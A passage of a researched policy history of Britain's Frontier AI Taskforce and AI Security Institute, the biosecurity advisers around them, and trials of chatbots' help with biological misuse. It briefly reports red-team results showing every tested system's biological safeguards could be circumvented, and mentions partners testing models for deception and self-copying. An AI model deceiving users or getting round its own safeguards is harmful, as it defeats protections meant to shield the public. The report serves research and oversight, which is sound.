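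Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies involved, in 2025, with the fees going to charity, and Clifford later joined it as managing director of international affairs, according to openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. ACOBA found no suggestion that Sunak had made decisions in office in the hope of a job. Still, both men's more recent recollections of how helpful the AI companies were deserve some caution. Clifford's evidence to MPs is more useful because he gave it before either appointment.

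### Why Sunak called a summit

The evidence is strongest for the explanation that company leaders persuaded Sunak. They had repeated access to him, and he publicly cited the warnings of AI's pioneers. The Citizens and other critics saw a conflict of interest, because the companies stood to gain from whatever policy followed. But not all industry leaders wanted to focus on risk. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained about the focus on safety: "You're putting people off AI." In TIME's account of the May meeting, Sunak insisted on talking about risk, while his guests seemed content to discuss the economy.

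Voters' alarm could explain why ministers began to sound tougher, and the timing fits quite well. ChatGPT was already four months old when the white paper came out, but the two open letters and much of the press coverage came at about the same time or later. Voters' alarm does not explain why the government chose an international conference, which Gill thought was "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner".

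Sunak's wish for an international role explains that choice better. Britain had left the European Union and wanted to show that it could lead on technology by itself. It also had no leading AI company, because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Dunn argues that this left Sunak with little option but to bring other countries together. Gill added that a prime minister with perhaps less than a year left in office might see AI as his best chance of a legacy, and a welcome distraction from problems at home. But he thought Sunak should "be taken at his word" that the subject mattered. Ambition can explain why Sunak wanted to host a summit, but not why he made it about safety rather than, for example, economic growth.

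Other politicians were telling the Prime Minister that AI was urgent. Tony Blair and William Hague, former leaders of the two main parties, had published a joint plan for British science in February. They followed it in June with a report for the Tony Blair Institute on how Britain could lead in developing AI safely and successfully. The government had already announced the summit by then, so the second report cannot have prompted the decision to hold it.

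CLTR and its allies are most likely to have had influence through officials who were already thinking about extreme risks. Some of this thinking began well before ChatGPT. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had recruited a team at No 10 that often spoke to AI researchers and became increasingly worried, a former member wrote in The Spectator Australia (2023). According to the former member, some researchers were frightened by what they were building and thought superintelligence was much closer than the public realised. The government had also acknowledged long-term risks from AI in its 2021 strategy, and the Ministry of Defence had mentioned existential risks in 2022 after taking comments from CLTR. An official who had worked on those documents would have found the companies' warnings less strange in 2023.

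Outside experts also had room to influence the new science department. One source told Dunn that its senior officials had "outsourced technical understanding to universities and institutions". Meanwhile, the government was winding down its official panel of outside advisers, the AI Council, which held its last meeting on 21 June (Seger, 2024, *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*). CLTR could have provided some of the missing expertise, but no published account of how Sunak reached his decision names the think tank or any other biosecurity adviser.

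By March 2023, the Foreign Office had concluded that people might lose control of AI, and the science department had listed "AI biosecurity risks" among the dangers it planned to monitor. Ministers still chose light regulation that month and had announced no summit. They changed course only after the heads of the leading AI companies had warned Sunak in person and ChatGPT had made the subject familiar to voters.

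## The Frontier AI Taskforce and its biosecurity work

Ministers funded the taskforce in April 2023 to give Britain its own expertise in large AI models. By the time of the Bletchley summit, it was testing other developers' models for danger, and biology was one of its first subjects. Biosecurity specialists had more to offer in this work than in Downing Street that spring, because testers who ask a chatbot about dangerous pathogens need an expert to judge whether the answer would help an attacker.

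### From adopting AI to testing it

Ministers told the UK Parliament on 19 September 2023 that they had first funded the team to "help the UK adopt the next generation of safe AI". They said they had renamed it from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk.

The taskforce kept its older aims for a while. *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a summary published that month by the technology trade association techUK, still listed new uses for AI in the public sector and stronger British capabilities alongside safety research. Computer Weekly oversimplified the taskforce's origins when it reported that the government had originally created it to do safety research.

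The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report on the day it changed its name. In the report, its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that without a neutral tester "we risk AI companies marking their own homework". He also wrote that AI that could write software as well as people do could make cyberattacks worse, and that AI that was better at modelling biology "could escalate biosecurity threats". He did not explain the biology example or credit it to anyone, and he did not mention biosecurity again in the report. The government's announcement that day used only cyberattacks as its example, according to BusinessCloud.

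The taskforce also had a practical reason to move into testing. A small team could examine the leading models, but building a rival to them would have cost far more than the taskforce's £100 million. The AI companies had promised access in June, but it took time to arrange, and at the end of October Hogarth was still writing about working with them to secure it.

### A team counted in years of AI experience

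When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department (DSIT) employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join and had three years' experience. Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total was 50 years by early September and 150 by 30 October, the latter according to the Taskforce's second progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Neither progress report includes a headcount or a budget breakdown, so the share that went to biology is unknown.

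Hogarth's total counted only years of experience in AI research, so a virologist's laboratory experience would not have added to it. His early recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and American AI safety organisations. Yarin Gal, the first research director, ran a machine learning group at Oxford and kept his post there. David Krueger, who advised on the research programme, came from Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning lab, where his group worked on AI rather than disease.

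Some of the managers had worked on the pandemic response. Ollie Ilott, the director, had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic before moving to the prime minister's private office. Nate Burnikell, the head of safety, had worked in the government's Covid-19 Taskforce, according to his UK government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Both were civil servants with experience of working quickly in a crisis, but neither was a biosecurity specialist or came from CLTR.

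The advisory board had seven members at first. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers, and Matt Clifford, the summit representative, was vice-chair. Three came from national security: the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The seventh, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a family doctor whom Hogarth had chosen to advise on using AI in medicine. The security officials could presumably see classified assessments of biological weapons, but none of the seven joined as a biosecurity expert.

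### The outside partners

The taskforce therefore got its biological expertise mainly from outside. In September it announced it would work with RAND, an American research institute, and named two RAND staff, Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton. Mouton was the first author of a study of how AI might help with large biological attacks, which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) cites.

The clearest biosecurity appointment came on 18 October, when the government announced contracts with three more organisations, Advai, Faculty AI and Gryphon Scientific. They would study how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and where existing safeguards were weak, according to the notice reproduced in SystemTek's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). Gryphon was an American consultancy that later became part of Deloitte. Amazon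 has since used the same team to test its own models, and its paper *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) credits the team with "unique experience at the intersection of artificial intelligence and biology".

CLTR published its own paper on AI and biological weapons on the day the government announced the Gryphon contract, according to Nelson and Rose's *Report launch*. Officials must have negotiated the contract earlier, so the published paper cannot have prompted it. CLTR might have shown officials a draft or talked to them over the summer, but there is no public evidence of either.

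By 30 October the taskforce had eleven partners. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023) grouped their expertise under biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, covered cybersecurity, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is misleading its users, covered deceptive behaviour. ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for those companies to see whether the models could copy themselves and survive without human help.

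For these organisations and people, "working with the taskforce" could mean anything from a salaried job to an occasional conversation.

| Type of tie | Examples from 2023 | Biosecurity specialists named |
|---|---|---|
| Job in the taskforce | Yarin Gal, Jade Leung, Ollie Ilott | None |
| Secondment (an outside employer lends a member of staff) | Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project, who worked on tests for social effects | None |
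| Contract for a set piece of work | Advai, Faculty AI, Gryphon Scientific | Gryphon Scientific |
| Partnership, with no terms given | RAND, ARC Evals, Redwood Research | Christopher Mouton of RAND |
| Seat on the advisory board | Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, the director of GCHQ | None |
| Consultative role | David Krueger | None |
| Informal advice | No list published | None |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) would most naturally appear in the last row. Its fairly detailed list of work for government up to spring 2024 includes a roundtable with the science secretary but no partnership with the taskforce. In March 2024 CLTR was still making public recommendations about what the taskforce's successor should assess, as an outside organisation would.

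### The biosecurity specialists who came later

Jade Leung linked CLTR to the taskforce before Bletchley, but she worked on AI. She had been on CLTR's board in 2021 and joined the taskforce from OpenAI in October 2023. She had led the company's work on how to govern very advanced AI, and Hogarth recommended her Oxford doctoral thesis on the subject to readers. She became chief technology officer of the successor body within about seven months. Her hiring shows that the taskforce recruited from CLTR's circle, but it is poor evidence that biosecurity advisers had influence, because her experience at OpenAI and expertise in AI governance are enough to explain why Hogarth wanted her.

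The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published by the taskforce's successor, the AI Security Institute, lists two biosecurity researchers from the same circle among its contributors. One of them, Jonas Sandbrink, had worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, advised Google DeepMind on biosecurity and served as a biological security adviser at the Cabinet Office, according to a biography from the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. The biography is undated, so it is unclear whether he was at the Cabinet Office while officials were rewriting the Biological Security Strategy. Hogarth did not name him in either of the 2023 reports.

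The other contributor is Sophie Rose. By late 2025 a Sophie Rose was leading the AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team, according to its job advert *Research Engineer-Scientist (Mitigations)*. The advert gives no biography, but she is almost certainly the researcher who built CLTR's biosecurity programme. CLTR's Rose was still at the think tank on 30 April 2024, when she gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). If she did move to the institute, she did so at least six months after Bletchley.

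Sandbrink and Rose had also held fellowships on ending biological weapons at the Council on Strategic Risks, an American think tank. So few people worked on AI and biology that any government wanting to test models for biological misuse would probably have recruited from the same small group. Their later jobs show that the institute valued their knowledge, but don't show that they had persuaded the government to set it up.

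Others came by different routes. Konstantin Sietzy, a deputy director, had worked on health security and pandemic preparedness for nearly a decade at the consultancy McKinsey, according to a conference profile, AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy*. His unit at the institute studies AI's effects on society. An academic at Birmingham joined the government's Biosecurity Leadership Council in September 2023 and had a related project, "AISI LLM testing", according to the University of Birmingham's *Biosecurity Leadership Council*. That academic is a direct link between the biosecurity strategy and AI model testing that does not run through CLTR.

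### Why biology was a good subject for testing

The taskforce had to produce results for a summit within months, and biology had practical advantages over most other AI dangers. One was that the security services already saw biological weapons as a threat. An international treaty has banned them since 1975, and officials had already rated the risk of a biological attack in the national risk assessment. Experts disagreed sharply about whether people might lose control of AI, but the deliberate misuse of a pathogen was a familiar fear, and the only new question was whether AI made it more likely.

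The government also already employed people who could help, at a defence laboratory that studies biological agents and a health agency that handles dangerous diseases. Many of their staff have security clearance, which matters because testers have to discuss information that could help an attacker. In its 2026 advert for a *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, the AI Security Institute welcomed experience from both organisations and required the most thorough kind of vetting, which typically calls for about ten years' residence in the UK. A new team would have struggled to wait for vetting in 2023, so borrowing people who had already passed it was quicker.

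Testers can also measure a model's knowledge of biology with a kind of exam. They write the questions, specialists decide what a good answer should contain, and scientists answer the same questions so that their marks can be compared with the model's. The AI Security Institute later built two such sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent on the biology set and 48 per cent on the chemistry set, which gave the institute a human standard to measure models against. For tests of whether a model can escape human control, there is no comparable pool of human experts.

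But a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. Biology requires laboratory skill, equipment and materials as well as knowledge, so someone with excellent written advice may still fail. The institute therefore also runs trials that measure how much a model helps people. It keeps its riskiest questions secret, which is sensible but means outsiders have to take some of its results on trust.

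The taskforce could have recognised these advantages without a think tank. OpenAI and Clifford had both publicly discussed biological weapons by June, and the taskforce was recruiting from the AI companies, so it could have picked up the subject from them. Biosecurity experts were probably more important to the design of the tests.

### "Silicon Valley doomers"

Some journalists thought the taskforce was listening to the wrong people. In September 2023 Politico published Laurie Clarke's "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". In October The Citizens released a dossier on four people connected with the taskforce, and published a version in the newspaper Byline Times as "Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce". The journalists argued that AI companies and effective altruists were drawing attention to a remote apocalypse and away from biased algorithms,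 monopolies and election disinformation. They thought the companies gained from this because it hid their present failings and might lead to rules that kept out competitors.

Their case rested on money and past jobs:

- **Paul Christiano** had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and was living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had co-founded and whose testing team, ARC Evals, was now a partner of the taskforce.
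- **David Krueger** had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism, and had helped to obtain another $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy for Mila, Bengio's research centre in Montreal.
- **Yoshua Bengio** ran Mila while it received $10 million from Google in three grants.
- **Matt Clifford**'s company had raised £130 million in 2022 from investors who again included two founders of DeepMind.

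Most of this was on the public record. The point about Christiano deserved an answer, because he sat on the advisory board of a government body that had partnered with part of his own organisation. Other details were weaker. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" his grants, but a university researcher normally spends such money on students, staff and computers. Google's support for Mila does not obviously explain why Bengio would warn of catastrophe, since Google was selling AI.

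The critics also said little about the three national security officials on the board, who had no reported ties to effective altruism and knew much more about secret government work than about the technology industry. They probably had some say in what the taskforce tested. The taskforce also paid attention to present harms. By the end of October it had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who specialised in the social harms of AI, and "societal harm" was one of four subjects it planned to demonstrate at the summit. Chowdhury's formal role had ended by February 2024, when Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that she would collaborate in other ways, while Krueger returned to academic work and advocacy.

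Hogarth had written in the first progress report that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. A government notice in October added that he and DSIT were responsible for dealing with any conflicts of his own. DSIT did not reply when Byline Times asked what the policy meant in practice for everyone else. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the taskforce, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and so missed a very large gain. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion three years later.

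Neither The Citizens nor Byline Times named a biosecurity adviser or mentioned CLTR. They could have drawn a connection through Krueger, whose grants included $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had also recommended most of CLTR's early money. Leung's appointment might have interested them too, but the taskforce announced it only two days before the summit. The Citizens had concentrated on people with named roles, so it would have missed an organisation that gave informal advice. Even so, two hostile investigations into who was influencing the taskforce found AI researchers, investors and AI companies, but no pandemic specialists.

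Biological misuse does not fit neatly into either of the critics' categories, distant extinction and present harm. An attack with a modified virus would not need superintelligent AI, but nobody had yet suffered one in which a chatbot helped. The Citizens and Byline Times neither accepted biological testing as ordinary security work nor attacked it as another speculative fear, though a journalist who opposed the focus on existential risk could have done either.

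The complaint continued after the summit and came from different political directions. In December a writer for the contrarian magazine spiked declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and blamed Silicon Valley billionaires' money (*Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI*, 2023). The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, later cited Clarke's Politico article in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* and argued that worries about existential risk had often overshadowed a long list of material harms and distracted governments from enforcing existing laws.

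### The AI Safety Institute and its new name

Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that the taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute. Chemical and biological testing became more prominent there. When Hogarth set out the institute's programme in February 2024, he limited its work on misuse to cyberattacks and to chemistry and biology. By then it had 23 technical researchers and more than 20 partners, and had begun testing models before their release. That May it published its first results, which covered chemistry and biology as one of four areas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

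The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. A later job advert from the institute, *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models*, listed chemical and biological weapons first among the risks, ahead of cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control. The institute had begun by helping Britain to adopt AI, but now described its work mainly in terms of national security.

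By May 2026 the AI Security Institute had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, The New York Times reported, and was larger and better funded than its American counterpart. It had no power to regulate, and companies did not tell it how they trained their best models. Its chemical and biological team included virologists, bacteriologists, biosecurity policy specialists and software engineers. In its advert for a virologist that summer, the institute said it planned to "hugely scale" the team's work over the following year.

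In 2026 the government was also preparing a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, a non-profit that would use AI and classified information to design treatments, improve disease surveillance and study how pathogens evolve. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Deputy Director, AI Biosecurity Lab*, senior ministers had agreed to the plan, and the department wanted a deputy director to raise money for it from philanthropists and industry as well as the Treasury. Toby Ord had suggested a similar mix of public and charitable money for his extreme risks institute in 2021. The deputy director would report to the leaders of the AI Security Institute, including its chief technology officer, the post Leung held.

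## What the advisers said about AI and biological misuse, and how it has held up

By autumn 2023, the taskforce was preparing to test the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Biosecurity specialists worried about chatbots too, but much of their concern was about specialised biological tools, which a summit on frontier AI could easily leave out.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

The usual distinction between the risks of chatbots and those of biological design tools comes from Jonas Sandbrink, an Oxford biosecurity researcher who later contributed to the AI Security Institute's work. In June 2023, he argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that chatbots would mainly widen access to existing knowledge. A chatbot could explain specialist material to a beginner, raise questions the beginner had not thought to ask, and suggest why an experiment had failed. Biological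 design tools, a term he introduced, would instead increase the maximum possible harm, because they might help experts make something worse than anything in nature. He thought they might also tempt governments that had previously found biological weapons too unpredictable to use.

Virologists in a state laboratory have little to learn from a chatbot that explains undergraduate biology, and a beginner cannot do much with a protein-design program. Sandbrink was most concerned that chatbots might become able to operate the design tools, which would give more people access to more dangerous abilities.

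Sandbrink called these risks "still largely speculative". The best-known evidence at the time was a one-hour exercise in which students without scientific training got worrying advice from chatbots. He pointed out that it had no comparison group using only the internet, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. He asked for studies that made this comparison, and most later trials did.

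Open Philanthropy, which later became a major funder of CLTR, paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research, so the journalists who traced effective altruist money around the taskforce could have included him. But his argument does not depend on superintelligence or on AI escaping human control.

The distinction matters for policy because only a handful of companies built the leading chatbots in 2023, so a prime minister could invite all of them to a meeting, while design tools had many more makers. Sandbrink noted that these makers often released their tools for anyone to download. Once people have downloaded a tool, its makers cannot withdraw it or enforce conditions on its use. A promise from OpenAI to let the government test its next chatbot would not affect such a tool.

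### CLTR's report of October 2023

CLTR's main publication on the subject was *AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*, by Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose, which came out two weeks before the summit. They wrote in their launch note that they wanted to make "a more specific case for where and how" AI might contribute to misuse. They divided the path from malicious intent to deliberate release into steps and examined how AI tools, particularly specialised biological ones, might affect each.

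Nelson had worked on this kind of model before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 she and Anders Sandberg, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a "risk chain" comparing the dangers from amateurs, disgruntled scientists and governments. The 2023 report applied similar reasoning to AI. Biosecurity expertise clearly contributed something here that an AI company was less likely to have to hand.

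An example with invented numbers shows why the steps matter. Suppose an attacker must succeed at five steps and has an even chance at each, so the overall chance of success is 1 in 32. If AI makes one step certain, the overall chance only doubles, to 1 in 16. But if one step were a bottleneck with a 1 in 100 chance of success, and AI raised that to 1 in 2, the overall chance would be fifty times higher. A dull AI tool that removes the main obstacle could therefore add much more risk than an impressive one that doesn't.

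Nelson and Rose also sorted biological tools into classes and considered what the tools in each class could do, how mature those abilities were and which uses carried a high risk of misuse. One aim was to let a government watch the classes that mattered and leave the rest of biology alone. CLTR's later work mentions protein-design tools, programs that assemble genomes and software that simulates experiments.

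Nelson and Rose warned that without a "calibrated understanding" people might overstate the threat or fail to notice it. This was a restrained message for a think tank whose subject was about to receive worldwide attention. Because the warning allows for both errors, it is hard to prove wrong, so CLTR's more specific claims over the following six months are a better test of its judgement.

### Risk assessments before tests

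On 27 March 2024 Smith, Rose and colleagues on CLTR's biosecurity team published their recommendations to the government. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* recommended that the government regularly review the scientific literature and consult experts to find out what biological tools could do. It also recommended that the AI Safety Institute (formerly the taskforce) and the main public research funder support work on technical safeguards, such as blocking a tool from producing harmful sequences or limiting some functions to approved users. Finally, it recommended that the science department (DSIT) write guidelines for developers, which would be voluntary at first.

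They did not ask for a law. They thought nobody yet understood the risks or possible safeguards well enough to say which tools a law should cover.

More surprisingly, the advisers said the government should not simply copy its chatbot tests when assessing biological tools. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues supported testing frontier models but thought testing biological tools was impractical in the near term. The table combines their reasons with Sandbrink's distinction.

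| | General-purpose model | Biological tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the leading ones | A few AI companies | Many university groups and companies |
| Who can use it | Anyone who can type a question | People with technical training, which differs from tool to tool |
| Main worry | More people could cause harm | The worst possible harm could increase |
| How to choose which to test | By developer or computing power | No reliable sign |
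| Can testers reuse a test? | Often, though differences between models cause problems | Rarely, as a test of protein design does not work for genome assembly |

Computing power was a poor guide to risk because some of the best biological tools needed little of it. Smith and colleagues gave the example of AlphaFold 2, whose training took about 3 × 10²¹ calculations, a tiny fraction of what companies used to train leading chatbots. Tests could also be dangerous, because to find out whether a tool could perform a step in making a weapon, testers might have to work out how to perform that step and write it down.

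They proposed starting with a broad review of published work. If a class of tools looked risky but the literature did not settle whether it was, experts could try to get harmful results from those tools. Their findings could then become automated tests for later tools.

This was sensible advice for a small team with a limited budget, but a review of published research finds a dangerous ability only after someone has published it, and by then the tool may already be free to download. Voluntary guidelines would help only with careful developers.

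Other specialists reached similar conclusions. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* also calls recurring literature reviews the "natural first step". In *Bio x AI*, a collection of policy proposals from the Federation of American Scientists, Rose and her colleague Richard Moulange urged American policymakers to take an evidence-based approach. GovAI and CLTR both had roots in Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, though, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

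CLTR then took on some of the monitoring itself. It has been working with RAND on a "risk register" for biological tools, according to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*. The field has become harder to follow. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a scientific review, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Most tools have harmless uses, so the total is a poor measure of danger. But Webster and colleagues judged in 2025 that 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than 60 per cent of those were fully open source. Another survey of 375 tools found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

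### Rose's evidence to the Lords

On 30 April 2024 Rose answered questions from the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee. The first came from Martin Rees, who had endorsed CLTR's first report and found the subject "really scary". Rose said that enhancing a known pathogen was a very sophisticated task that she would not expect a biology undergraduate to manage, although such abilities were becoming more accessible.

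She also told peers that RAND and OpenAI had found AI not "particularly helpful" in planning an attack. But planning was only one part of the process, and she thought AI might help more in the laboratory. When an experiment fails, a junior scientist usually asks a more experienced colleague what went wrong, and people without such a colleague often get stuck. A chatbot could give that advice instead, particularly once it could analyse photographs of results.

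Rose praised the AI Safety Institute and wanted it to keep testing how much models added to what an internet search could provide. She thought understanding of the risks was "too premature" for regulation, but that the risks might eventually justify it. She was also cautious about having models withhold information, because an attacker's questions might sound like a PhD student's for much of the process. The other witness, Piers Millett of a biosecurity organisation, said the authorities had a much better chance of stopping an attacker at the point of turning a digital design into physical DNA. Both witnesses therefore spent much of the session on screening DNA orders, which the biosecurity community already advocated.

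Rose said that in the previous year her work had narrowed to deliberate misuse, and that most of it now concerned either DNA screening or AI in the life sciences. So AI became a main subject for CLTR's biosecurity programme around spring 2023, about when it did for Downing Street. The programme could still help officials decide what to test, but it can hardly have spent years pressing ministers on the risk of AI being misused in biology.

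### The first trials

In the first of the studies that Rose mentioned, RAND (2024) asked teams to plan a biological attack on paper. It gave randomly chosen teams one of two chatbots as well as the internet, and the others only the internet. Experts then scored the plans. The comparison involved 36 people with varying expertise. Scores were slightly higher with one chatbot and slightly lower with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the chatbots of summer 2023.

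In a larger trial, published in January 2024, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. It again compared the internet alone with the internet plus a chatbot, in this case GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the chatbot scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. These differences were not statistically significant either.

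Rose summarised both studies fairly. They were good evidence against the claim that 2023 chatbots had made biological attacks easy, and they supported CLTR's warning about overstatement. But they were too small to rule out a modest effect, and RAND's teams used public chatbots that sometimes refused to answer. OpenAI avoided this by giving its participants a research version with fewer restrictions. Both trials tested written plans, so they did not measure the laboratory help that Rose thought more important.

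### Chatbots overtake the experts

The models have improved greatly since then. The AI Security Institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models first beat biologists with doctorates on its open-ended questions in early 2024. By 2025 the best model scored up to roughly 61 per cent, compared with the experts' 38 per cent.

Rose's point about troubleshooting has held up particularly well. In mid-2024, months after she spoke to the Lords, the institute saw a model outperform human experts at it. By late 2025 every frontier model it tested could outperform them, and the best scored almost 90 per cent higher. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts at interpreting photographs of experiments.

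The institute also found that AI helped people without scientific training to write instructions for a virology procedure. Their odds of producing a feasible set were 4.7 times those of people using only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are not the same as probabilities, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have. This is a large effect, and very different from the results of the first trials.

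AI companies changed their precautions in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking, and Google DeepMind added protections to a Gemini model after the model triggered an internal warning. In 2023, researchers had found very little evidence that chatbots helped with this kind of misuse. Two years later, the three companies had no proof that their models were dangerous, but they could not find enough evidence that the models were safe to release without extra protection.

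These safeguards work fairly well but not perfectly. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute found models vulnerable to "even basic" tricks. Its *Trends Report* compared two later systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get round the first system's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get round the second's. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. It found much less progress in safeguarding models that anyone can download, because users can cheaply remove the protections.

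### The argument about hands-on skill

Many sceptics accept that AI models contain a lot of biological knowledge, but object that an attack also takes materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, from December 2024, makes a version of this argument and calls for researchers to study the whole chain of steps in an attack before drawing conclusions. It takes its description of the chain from Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 paper, so Nelson, CLTR's head of biosecurity, supplied part of the framework for one of the best-known sceptical papers. The two sides disagree mainly about how much difference AI makes at each step.

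The companies' tests do not fully answer this objection. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that the tests arguably miss important physical obstacles and that companies often keep their methods secret.

The best evidence for the sceptics is a 2025 laboratory study in which the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices a series of practical tasks modelled on work with viruses, with or without help from AI. The AI group did about 1.4 times as well overall, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made the novices a quarter less successful or more than doubled their success. The difference was not statistically significant overall or for any single task, although one task came close.

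Many people took this as confirmation that practical skill was the barrier. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the chatbots' answers by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that the models of mid-2025 had often given participants incorrect advice. Some novices had failed with bad instructions, so the trial could not show how they would have done with good ones. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. These findings weaken the sceptics' best result but do not reverse it, because a new trial is needed to find out whether better advice leads to better lab work.

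In October 2026 a team of seven from SecureBio, with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, went further. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) argued that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on attackers' inexperience. SecureBio exists to reduce biological threats and might be expected to take them seriously. But many people have basic laboratory skills, and the sceptics' argument is much weaker for them than for complete beginners.

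The AI Security Institute has also reported that novices with AI can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It has not published the full results, and diligent participants may have been more likely both to consult the model and to succeed. The public evidence from laboratories is therefore weaker than the evidence from written tests.

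### Novices or scientists?

Most of these studies were about beginners, a focus CLTR now considers a mistake. Moulange, its manager for AI and biosecurity policy, argued in a 2026 interview that the field had been too fixated on novices and that "mid-tier" actors were the real danger, according to Wiblin. He also advises on the subject for the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments agreed to at Bletchley. The interviewer told listeners that his wife worked at CLTR, according to the transcript from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism.

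There were hints of this in OpenAI's early trial, where the experts gained more than the students. More recent results are clearer. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with the company's model, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plan was not fully workable. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also describes significant gains in controlled trials for people with modest scientific backgrounds. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five worrying cases of biological research on its chatbot, all of which it blocked. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), the users were scientists.

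The cases do not show that anyone was building a weapon, because worrying research can have an innocent purpose. But a policy designed around the lone amateur would focus too little on people who already have laboratory skills. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that measures how much AI helps such people. CLTR's emphasis has changed since 2023, though Rose had already told the Lords that a skilled individual or well-resourced group could do far more than an average person.

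### The specialised tools

Sandbrink's other claim, that biological tools could raise the ceiling of harm, has been tested much less. The US National Academies, in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), found "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of these tools, because most studies had looked at chatbots. According to a summary of the report, biological models were still poor at predicting how a pathogen causes disease, which makes the worst designs harder to achieve. Since then, researchers have used AI to design a working virus that infects only bacteria. This makes Sandbrink's claim more plausible than it was in 2023, but nobody has measured how far the ceiling has risen.

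The two kinds of software are also starting to merge, as Sandbrink expected. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, examined the risks from general-purpose agents that can plan a task and run specialised biological software for the user.

This partly vindicates the government's focus on frontier models. If people increasingly reach the specialised tools through a general-purpose agent, the company that runs the agent can refuse a request or report a suspicious user, which the university that released the tool cannot do. But many of the tools are free to download, and the AI Security Institute estimated in late 2025 that downloadable general-purpose models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Someone who downloaded both a tool and a model could avoid the AI companies, which strengthens the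 case for the DNA screening that CLTR had been recommending since 2021.

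## Biological misuse on the Bletchley agenda

CLTR's biosecurity team focused mainly on specialised biological tools, while the government had called its summit to discuss general-purpose models. The organisers still made biological misuse one of their main examples of the risks. They had chosen it by 4 September 2023, before the official consultation events and six weeks before CLTR published its report on AI and biological weapons.

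### September: the example comes first

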